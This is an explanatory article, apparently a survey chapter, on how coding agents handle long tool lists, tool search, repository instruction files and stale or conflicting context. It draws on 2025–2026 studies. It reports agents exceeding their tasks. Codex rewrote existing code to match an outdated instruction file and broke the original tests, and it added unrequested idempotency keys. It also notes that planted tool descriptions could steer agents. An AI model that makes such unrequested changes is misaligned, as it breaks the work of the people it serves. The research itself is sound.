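| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
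| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

All three are small models that were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Their scores fell by 9 to 10 percentage points between 10 and 100 tools. Laddha and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on longer lists. Its score barely changed between 100 and 500 tools, then fell from 87.4% at 500 to 65% at 2,000. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation, *Tool search tool*, that Claude's choices get significantly worse beyond 30 to 50 tools, but gives no data for that threshold.

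Some of the errors in HumanMCP may be harmless. Only one tool counted as correct for each request, and a longer list is more likely to contain another that would have worked. The requests were also artificial. GPT-4o-mini wrote them in five styles, ranging from a vague complaint to naming the tool, and GPT-4o checked them.

Another experiment in the paper helps separate the effect of similar tools from the effect of list length. A search program picked the ten tools closest to each request from a pool of 2,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose from those ten. The best search program included the right tool for 87.6% of requests, and final accuracy was 76%. The model therefore chose correctly about 87% of the time when the right tool was in the list, compared with 98.4% when the other nine tools were an ordinary sample. Both lists had ten tools, so length can't explain the gap. The closest matches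 to a request also tend to resemble one another, which probably made the choice harder. The two experiments may have used different requests, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Look-alike tools can also cause errors at the search stage, before the model sees any tools. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific problems and a library of 100, 250 or 500 small calculation tools. A search program retrieved three tools at a time, whatever the size of the library. Accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of 24 comparisons, mostly by less than three percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 35.8% to 24.0% on materials science, which was below the 30.1% it scored with no tools.

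Lu and colleagues call this "tool overload", although the model did not receive a longer list of tools. They suggest that near-duplicates, such as two heat calculators with slightly different assumptions, push the right tool out of the search results, or confuse the model if they are retrieved together. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-3.5-turbo's physics score rose from 60.0% to 64.2% with the larger library. All three models tested, including GPT-4o, are old.

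A long list of tools can also make an agent use tools less. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ordinary computer tasks, such as installing an extension in a code editor. At each step, the agent could click and type on the screen or call a tool. The harness normally showed it only the tools relevant to the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown all 158 tools instead, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The entire loss came from tasks that a tool could speed up, and the share of those tasks that the model completed with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%.

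Gemini 2.5 Pro still succeeded twice as often with the full list of tools as with no tools, when it completed only 7.4% of tasks. The five-point loss is also not precise, since shuffling the order of the descriptions was enough to raise the success rate from 20.5% to 22.7%.

Jia and colleagues also plotted Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy against the number of available tools, and accuracy drops sharply at the highest numbers. But they counted only tools that were useful for the task, and tasks with many useful tools were harder even for an agent with no tools. The chart is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a long tool list. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier.

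### Letting the agent search for tools

Tool search keeps most descriptions out of the context until the agent needs them. In Anthropic's version, it works as follows:

1. The developer sends all the descriptions to Anthropic's interface and marks the ones that can wait.
2. The model receives only the search tool and the unmarked tools. Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most used tools unmarked.
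3. When the model needs something else, it writes a query, either in ordinary words or as a text pattern that matches several similar names.
4. The interface compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments in the catalogue and selects the three to five best matches.
5. The interface adds the full descriptions of those tools to the conversation, and the model calls the one it wants.

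The new descriptions come after the existing text, so the provider can still reuse its earlier computation.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search reduces the context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The company describes this as an 85% reduction, but its totals give 89%. An agent that needs most of its tools in every session would save far fewer tokens and still have to wait for the searches.

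Anthropic also reports that tool search improved accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic offers tool search to its customers, and its post doesn't say how many tasks or tools the tests included. Opus 4.5 did better with the full list of tools than Opus 4 did with search, so a better model removed much of the problem. Even so, search eliminated 42% of the newer model's errors, close to the 49% it eliminated for the older one.

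Anthropic's documentation lists tool search as incompatible with the sample calls that raised accuracy from 72% to 90%. Developers have to choose between the two features based on whether their agent more often picks the wrong tool or gives the right tool bad arguments.

The wording of the query strongly affects which tools a search returns. *Dynamic ReAct* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) first used the user's whole message as the query. One user wanted an agent to monitor Twitter mentions and direct messages, then put a list of replies to prioritise in Google Sheets. The search returned only Twitter tools, so the agent could not make the spreadsheet.

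In Gaurav and colleagues' preferred version, the model splits the request into single actions and writes a query for each. It passes the queries to search_tools, which finds 20 candidates per query, removes duplicates and keeps at most five tools from any one application. The model reads the results and passes its choices, usually fewer than five, to load_tools. For the Twitter request, it loaded two Twitter tools and two Google Sheets tools.

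This procedure requires at least two extra calls to the model. Gaurav and colleagues claim that an agent using it loads up to 50% fewer tools and completes at least as many tasks, but they publish no results for either claim.

### When search misses the right tool

When an agent fetches tools on demand, the right one may never reach the context, as with any material fetched this way. In the tests by Gaurav and colleagues, the top ten results included the right tool for only 64% to 72% of queries, depending on the search method. For the query "send email", their first method ranked several unrelated marketing tools near the top and left Outlook's email tool out of the top ten.

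A model then added likely uses to each description. For one search method, this raised the share of queries with the right tool in the top five from 48% to 60%, but the share for the top ten stayed at 68%. The richer descriptions moved right tools higher in the list but did not bring a larger share of them into the top ten.

Searching for relevant tools can make an agent less accurate than showing it every tool, if the search often misses the right one. When Laddha and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 Flash all 2,000 tools, it chose correctly 65% of the time. With ten tools chosen by BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by shared keywords, it chose correctly only 59% of the time, because BM25 included the right tool for 61% of requests. Anthropic offers BM25 as one of its two tool search methods. Its agents may do better, since the model writes the query itself and can try again after a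 bad result.

Mudunuri and colleagues got much better results on a smaller catalogue of 121 tools from five servers. The top three results included at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of 140 queries. But most queries had several relevant tools, and the top three contained only 59.6% of them on average. One relevant tool may be enough for a task with one action, but an agent that has to find a file, edit it and move it may need three. Of the five servers, the one with file tools had the smallest share of relevant tools in the top three, at 49.3%, probably because the tools for reading, writing and copying a file have such similar descriptions.

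An agent can also waste searches looking for specialised tools it doesn't need. Gaurav and colleagues describe how their agent wrote six queries for financial data tools when a user asked for a summary of recent earnings calls. After they made a general web search tool permanently available, the agent used that instead.

### How many tools to show

A longer list includes the right tool more often, but part of that improvement is luck. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, correct for this by comparing the search program with random choice:

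bits = log₂(share of lists that include the right tool / share expected by chance)

Suppose a catalogue holds 500 tools and only one is right. A random list of 3 tools includes it 0.6% of the time, and a random list of 100 includes it 20% of the time. A search program that always includes the right tool is therefore 167 times as likely to include it as a random list of 3 tools, an advantage of 7.4 bits, but only 5 times as likely as a random list of 100, an advantage of 2.3 bits. Once lengthening the list no longer makes the program more likely to include the right tool, each doubling of the list's length reduces this advantage by one bit.

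Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program that chooses the length of the list for each request. It reads the search results in order and decides after each tool whether to stop. On a catalogue of 370 tools, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50 tools. By the formula, the short lists score 5.5 bits and the 50-tool lists score 2.7.

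They then tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in HumanMCP, would choose the right tool from such lists. Retraining the program for this test made its lists shorter. The last column shows their formula applied to the results.

| Tools shown | Right tool is in the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Right overall | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
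| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

Claude chose better from the shorter lists, but always showing five tools gave the best overall result. It beat the adaptive lists by only two of the 120 requests, so the two methods did about equally well. The number of bits shows how much a search program improves on chance, but ranking the three methods by bits reverses the order of their overall results. A developer who chose the list length with the most bits would therefore have picked the worst option.

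The gap between 93.1% and 87.1% also overstates the benefit of short lists. Short lists include the right tool mostly when the request is easy, so Claude faced easier choices. On 23 harder requests, where the search program had ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude got 60.9% right with five tools and about 48% with the adaptive lists, which often left the right tool out.

Similar tools are still a problem for this newer model. When the right tool was on a list of only five, the model picked the wrong one about 13% of the time. Some of these mistakes might not have mattered in practice, since the catalogue contained functions with names as close as calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area. Claude also had to pick exactly one tool, whereas a real agent could search again or ask the user.

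### Extensions that contradict each other

Developers often install extensions, packages that give a coding agent new tools, instructions or both. Different people write these extensions and may test each one only in isolation. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) describes how they can conflict when they share a context window. If one tool is described as "manage authentication settings" and another as "configure identity and access", a request to set up a login fits both, and the model may pick a different one each time.

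Extensions can also add conflicting instructions to the context. In another of Microsoft's examples, a tool description tells the model always to use version 3 of a software library, while the repository's instruction file says that the team uses version 2 for compatibility with older systems. According to Microsoft, the model's choice depends on the order of the two instructions, how forcefully each is worded and the model's training, and it can change between runs. The conflict in this example is accidental, but an attacker could plant such a description deliberately.

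Tool search wouldn't settle this conflict if the task really needs the tool, since the search would load the description along with its advice.

To find the cause of such problems, Microsoft recommends measuring the agent's results without extensions and then adding them one at a time. When results get worse, the developer removes the earlier extensions in turn. If the new extension helps on its own but makes results worse when combined with one particular extension, the two probably conflict, and their authors need to change their wording. If it makes results worse whenever the total number of extensions passes a certain point, the context is probably too full, and the developer needs to shorten or remove something.

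The method is sensible but laborious. Fifteen extensions form 105 pairs, and each combination needs several runs because the model's choices vary. Removing an extension removes both its length and its meaning, so the test can confuse their effects. Replacing the extension with neutral text of the same length, as Liu did in the code experiments, would separate them better. Microsoft says it has measured an extension that helped alone but did harm when one other was present. It doesn't publish the results, so it's unclear how common such conflicts are.

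Microsoft advises authors to use their product's specific terms and to cut a description from 200 tokens to 50 if the shorter text conveys the same purpose. Specific terms would help the model tell the two login tools apart. They wouldn't resolve the conflicting instructions about the library version, because both are already clear. The team could add to its instruction file that version 2 applies even when a tool recommends version 3, but it would first have to notice the conflict.

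## Do repository instruction files help coding agents?

A team that writes "use version 2 of this library" in its repository instruction file relies on the harness to load the file and the model to follow it. Tests from 2026 show that agents follow many such instructions, but doing so rarely helps them solve more tasks.

### How the file gets into the context

An instruction file is ordinary text, usually in the top folder of the repository, and the harness recognises it by name. Codex loads AGENTS.md, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), Claude Code reads the top folder's CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the work touches that subfolder. It ignores AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md contains the line "@AGENTS.md", which imports it.

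Once the harness loads the file, it sends the text with every call. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study from ETH Zurich, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The files averaged 641 words, or roughly 800 to 1,070 tokens, and the longest had 2,003 words. Even the longest takes up far less space than the tool descriptions in the earlier budget, so the instructions in a typical file matter much more than its length.

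Besides commands and conventions, many of the files describe the project. Eight of the 12 repositories had a file with an overview of the codebase, and four of those overviews listed its folders one by one. Much of the advice is very general. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rules files for the coding tool Cursor, found many that recommend modularity or type safety, which any experienced developer already knows about. Most harnesses also have a command that makes the model look through the repository and write the file.

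### What an agent can't work out from the code

The best reason to have such a file is that projects differ in ways the code doesn't show. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Dang, Goh and colleagues extracted 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. Django requires an issue number in every commit message, the note that accompanies a saved change, whereas Flask forbids one. An agent might infer this from old commit messages, but only if it thought to check them. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project, so a model can't rely on what it learned from other projects.

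McMillan tested a line in CLAUDE.md that required every new or changed function to begin with the comment "// @tracked", which no agent would add by accident. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, but with it about two thirds did in most versions of the experiment. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar effect in real instruction files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

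### Success rates and costs

The ETH Zurich study, from February 2026, tested whether this influence makes agents more successful. It first used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories. None of the repositories had an instruction file, so the researchers had each agent generate one with its recommended command and compared the results with those of an agent without one.

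Popular repositories are unusually well documented, so Gloaguen and colleagues also built CTXBench, a set of 138 bug fixes and new features from the 12 lesser-known repositories. On these tasks, they could compare agents given the developers' own file, a generated file or no file. GPT-5.2 wrote the task descriptions and the additional tests, and the researchers reviewed them. An agent solved a task if its code passed all the tests. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

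| Model and harness | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini in Codex | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average on CTXBench | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 21% of the time. By a rough calculation from that figure, the true effect could be anywhere from a 1-point loss to a 6-point gain. Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on CTXBench and by 0.5 on SWE-bench Lite, and chance could easily explain both drops. Developers' files did better than generated ones by a margin that chance is less likely to explain.

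The increase in cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. With the developers' files it rose by about 19%, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2. (The paper's text calls 19% the maximum, but its own cost figures make it the average.)

### Why following instructions didn't solve more tasks

Instruction files raised costs mainly because agents did more work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They found no relation between the instruction file's length and the cost of a task. On CTXBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 45 steps per task with the developers' file and 41 without. GPT-5.2 also wrote 20% more reasoning text.

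This work raises the success rate only if it gives the agent something it would otherwise lack. An instruction to run the tests doesn't help an agent that would have run them anyway, or one that can't fix the bug the tests reveal. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the success rate. The user may still want those tests, since an agent that checks its work is easier to trust, but the success rate doesn't measure that benefit.

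Overviews of the codebase failed because they didn't lead agents to the right files sooner. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an overview, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

Generated files mostly repeated information available elsewhere in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, generated files improved success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. The result suggests that generated files can help in projects with no documentation, which may be why some developers report good experiences with them.

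Instruction files can also reduce an agent's work. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with an AGENTS.md wrote 20% less output on average, and that their median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds. Much of the reduction in output came from a few runs with very high output. This result need not contradict the ETH Zurich study, because a file can add steps by requiring more checks or remove them by preventing a long, useless search.

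### A test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) gives an example of such a saving. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. The tasks came from three Python repositories whose instruction files had 248 to 1,236 words. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with the whole file put into the context by the harness, and with a project wiki whose pages it could open on demand. Of 291 completed runs, 288 produced a usable score.

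| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Whole file in the context | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

With the whole file, Claude Code had one more success and Codex had one fewer. The study was far too small to detect a moderate effect, because repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome. In Khatri's simulation, 17 tasks were enough to detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably took 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri estimates that the true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but concedes that the study can't establish this.

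Khatri examined four attempts that had narrowly failed and found that in none of them was the agent missing a fact the file could have supplied. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Khatri then reran two of these tasks, and the file didn't turn a consistent failure into a success for either agent.

The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in the context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. These figures come from five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Codex showed no such reduction.

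Gloaguen and colleagues tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and costs rose for both. So earlier studies can't have disagreed because one tested OpenAI's agents and the other Anthropic's, as Khatri suggests.

### Does a shorter file work better?

Practitioners often advise keeping the file short and placing important rules prominently. McMillan tested this advice in May 2026 using the "// @tracked" comment. The study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, 50 for each version of the file, and more than 16,000 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

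When the rule was near the top of the file, agents added the comment to 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. These differences could be due to chance, and a further statistical analysis favoured "no effect of size" by about ten to one. The result is consistent with the evidence that long contexts cause errors, because even 500 lines are probably less than 10,000 tokens, a small part of the context window.

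McMillan then kept the file at 250 lines and moved the rule. Compliance was 67.7% at line 2, 64.0% in the middle and 61.8% on the last line, without the dip in the middle that *Lost in the Middle* found in longer texts. The evidence on position is weaker than the evidence on size, because the 5.9-point gap between top and bottom has a margin of error of about the same size. The true advantage of the top line could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points, but there is no drawback to putting the most important rule there.

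Splitting the guidance over several files made no detectable difference either, nor did an instruction in AGENTS.md that forbade comments of this kind.

The task affected compliance far more than the layout of the file did. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built a new dashboard page but to only 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. On average, each further function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment. At that rate, compliance of 80% on the first function would drop to 64% by the fifteenth. The decline was steep for the dashboard and absent on average in a task that added a login system. McMillan analysed the decline only after noticing it in the data. In sessions where the agent broke the rule, it typically first did so at the fourth function, so the usual cause can't be a summary that dropped the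 rule late in a long session.

### House rules and prohibitions

A fair objection to the ETH Zurich study is that many instruction files aren't meant to help an agent pass tests. If a project requires an issue number in commit messages, maintainers may reject a patch that lacks one even if it passes every test.

Dang and colleagues turned their 823 rules into programs that check an agent's work, then ran four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks. In one condition, the agent received the web address of the project's rules and an instruction to consult them. It retrieved any of their text in only 12.6% of runs. In the other, the agent was told to read a local file containing the rules, and it opened the file in 91.6% of runs. With the local file, compliance rose by about 9 percentage points, to 64% in one harness and 67% in the other, while the share of tasks solved changed by at most one point.

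The gain depended heavily on the kind of rule, as the results for OpenHands, one of the harnesses, show:

| Kind of rule | Agent had to fetch the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit messages and version control | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions of changes and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
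| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |

The file helped most with arbitrary local conventions. It barely changed coding style, which models mostly get right by default. Claude Opus 5 wrote the checking programs, and human reviewers rejected about 13% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable because the same programs scored both.

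Models are less likely to follow rules that go against their habits, which are the rules most worth writing down. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on rules placed in project files, prompts and tool descriptions. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed its default behaviour than on the whole set.

Some prohibitions had almost no effect. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict AI contributions. Quoting a disclosure rule in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%. But when the prompt quoted a rule that required the agent to refuse the work, three agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5's refusal rate rose only to 10%. Refusing means abandoning the user's task, so agents may follow narrower prohibitions, such as not editing a certain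 folder, more often.

Rules can also do damage when an agent follows them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file that included a rule to add idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request. The tasks didn't call for these keys, and another line in the file required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task and scored about the same as without the file. Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the instructions caused the drop, not the extra text. Dhuri ran each combination only once, so it is hard to predict how often this would happen.

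### What to put in the file

The evidence favours a file of specific instructions that the agent would not otherwise find or follow. This invented example would suit the repository with the TypeError:

```
- Run one test file with "uv run pytest <file>".
  The full suite takes 20 minutes.
- Put the issue number in every commit message.
- Do not change the arguments of public functions
  unless the task asks for it.
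```

The first entry names a tool and prevents slow test runs. The second is the kind of convention that improved most in tests by Dang and colleagues. The third states a constraint and its exception, so it doesn't conflict with a task as Dhuri's rule did. The entries don't list folders, advise writing modular code or copy anything from the README, the project's general introduction. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now, although a project without documentation may be an exception. Someone also has to keep the entries up to date as the project changes.

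Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted a required one-line comment from about a third of functions, even with the rule at the top of the instruction file. If a rule must hold every time, the team should also enforce it with software, such as a script that rejects any patch that changes a public function's arguments.

Few teams could measure whether their file helps the agent solve more tasks, since that may require testing it on more than a hundred tasks. Checking whether the agent follows a particular rule is much easier. In McMillan's experiment, compliance rose from 0% without the file to 68% with it, and 50 sessions in each condition were more than enough to show the difference.

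## What do agents do with stale or contradictory information?

Wrong information can enter an agent's context without any attacker, in four ways:

- A document was true when someone wrote it but has since expired.
- A tool result was true when the agent received it, but a later edit, often the agent's own, has overtaken it.
- Two sources disagree, and the model has to follow one of them.
- The model made a mistake earlier, and its wrong statement is still in the context.

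Outdated text usually looks just like current text. To tell that it is outdated, the model has to compare it with something else, such as a version number or the current file.

### A coding task with two outdated sources

In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent to add a time limit to a project's download function and then use the function in a new report. The project uses version 3 of a networking library, which measures time limits in milliseconds instead of the seconds used in version 2.

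| Step | What the agent does | What goes wrong | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads client.py and finds `download(url, retries=3)` | Nothing yet | |
| 2 | Retrieves a manual page that gives time limits in seconds | The page describes version 2 | The page's version number, compared with the project's list of libraries |
| 3 | Changes the function to `download(url, limit=30, retries=3)` | Downloads stop after 30 milliseconds, not 30 seconds | A test with a real download |
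| 4 | Writes `download(url, 5)` in the report to allow five retries | The 5 now sets the time limit | A fresh read of client.py before writing the call |

The agent relies on a manual page that is out of date. At step 4, it also relies on its first reading of client.py, although its own patch to the file is further down in the context. Both mistakes produce valid code, so a test that uses a stand-in for the network could easily pass.

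A publication date on the manual page would help at step 2 only if the agent also knew when version 3 replaced version 2. Dates would be more useful at step 4, where the harness could mark the first reading of the file as older than the file's latest change.

### Files that change after the agent reads them

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested whether models rely on information that has changed since they read it. It used 40 questions that require facts from several documents, and replaced one or more of those facts with false versions. Once the agent had read a false version, the benchmark restored the correct one. The agent could reopen the file, but in the basic condition nothing indicated that the file had changed.

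| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used by GLM 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 409,000 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 431,000 |
| Required look at the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 | 663,000 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 390,000 |
| Files never changed (control) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 220,000 |

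The alert worked mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reopened a file after an alert, and in only 6 of the other 22. A harness that forces the agent to reread the file should therefore help more than one that only adds a warning.

Concord, the automatic repair system, records which file and version each tool result came from. When the file changes slightly, Concord corrects the old text in the context. After a larger change, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. It can't correct a plan or summary that the model has already based on the old text. Changing earlier text also forces the provider to repeat some of its computation, so the token counts may understate how much computation the repair takes.

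The perfect scores come from a test that suits the method, since Concord detects only edits made through one particular tool. The benchmark also changed the files without telling the agent. An agent that edits a file itself has the patch in its context, so models may make fewer such mistakes after their own edits, but the test didn't measure this.

The editing tool can also catch some outdated readings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends tools that find the text to replace by its exact wording, never by line number. If that text has changed since the agent read it, the wording no longer matches and the edit fails. This wouldn't prevent the mistake at step 4, because the agent was adding a call in a different file.

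### Documents that have expired

Outdated project documents can mislead an agent. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a specification for combat calculations that still named old data fields after programmers had replaced them. The agent connected its damage calculations to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. The project now has a script that compares recent code changes with the specifications and warns the agent when a specification may be out of date.

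A model may follow an outdated document even when it can answer correctly without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed. They first asked models each question without a document. When a model answered correctly, they asked it again with an outdated document in the context. When the models weren't told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%.

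These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but it may largely have been doing what the prompt asked, because the paper's main tests included this instruction. Rates were lowest for software, at 17% to 35% among four open models.

Developers retrieve documents because what a model learned in training may be out of date, so it makes sense for the model to follow them. The models in this study followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Training a model to rely less on retrieved text in general would make it less likely to follow these documents too. The model instead needs information about whether each document still applies.

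Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 of the reversals, keeping the document the same and changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. But few documents state when they will expire, so someone has to supply that date. The test also used old models. For the manual page in the coding example, a line such as "applies to version 2 only" would be more useful than the year of publication.

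### Current documentation against old training

The opposite problem arises when the document is current and the model's training is out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to functions in popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. Each model received a description of each change and was asked to write a short working example.

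With only the description, 74.6% of the examples made some use of the update, and 42.6% of those ran, so about a third of all the examples did both. With the full documentation, the share that ran rose from 42.6% to 66.4%. Asking the models to reason first or check their code against the documentation improved that share by about 11%, and checking helped more.

The models' training on older versions explains only part of these failures. When a model didn't use the update, it used the old function in 16.4% of cases and most often left out the required function altogether. Ninety-seven of the 270 changes introduced entirely new functions, so the models had no older version to learn. All 11 models are well behind current ones.

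These models seem too reluctant to follow documents, while those tested by Ahmed and colleagues followed them too readily. But the tasks differ. A model can repeat a document's recommendation fairly easily, whereas to write working code it must also get every argument right. It may accept that a function has changed and still use it incorrectly.

Retrieval doesn't solve this if it finds the wrong documentation. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), adding retrieved function descriptions raised compatibility with the required library version by 0.1 to 2.05 percentage points. The search used the text of the task, which described the programmer's goal but not the functions the code would need. The right function can also depend on which version is installed. In one task from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), programmers could take a mathematical function from one library, or from another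 if their version of the first was too old. A coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the web.

### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Repository instruction files go out of date too. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) cite a survey in which 23% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require "print" for progress messages while the code used a logging system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

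The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, so it had seen the code. Codex mentioned it in only two. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to training, which teaches models to rank instructions above tool results. The harness supplies the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the file contained an explicit command, while the code only showed what programmers had done before. Placing the same command in a tool result would help distinguish the two explanations.

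The code's convention was also more frequent, appearing throughout three to eight modules, and the agent read those modules after the instruction file. So neither repetition nor a later position was enough to outweigh the instruction. The experiment didn't vary repetition or position separately, however, so they may still matter when two sources have equal authority. Claude Code also made exceptions, following the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money and handle configuration.

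Xu and Wu repeated the test after adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when documentation contradicted it and to report each contradiction. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed.

But the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Suppose a team decides to replace "print" with logging and updates the instruction file first. The file is then newer than the code, and the added sentence would make the agent continue with the old convention. It fixes which source the agent follows without helping the agent find out which one is current. The request to report disagreements is safer, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included it, though Xu and Wu didn't test that request alone.

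### What similarity search cannot detect

Similarity search finds passages that are relevant to the question, but it doesn't measure whether they are current or true.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the search program has little basis for ranking the new one higher. It also has little basis for ranking a true statement above a false one that differs in a single number, whether the false one is a mistake or was written by an attacker.

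*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers, programs that sort the passages found by a first search. Each query asked for a current fact, such as who coaches a football team. The re-rankers ranked one passage with the current answer against 50 others, including older versions of the same Wikipedia page. Every passage had a date. Of the wrong passages ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, depending on the re-ranker and the wording of the query. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers prefer detailed passages even when they are obsolete. However, the percentages also depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If nine in ten were, a random order would produce a similar result.

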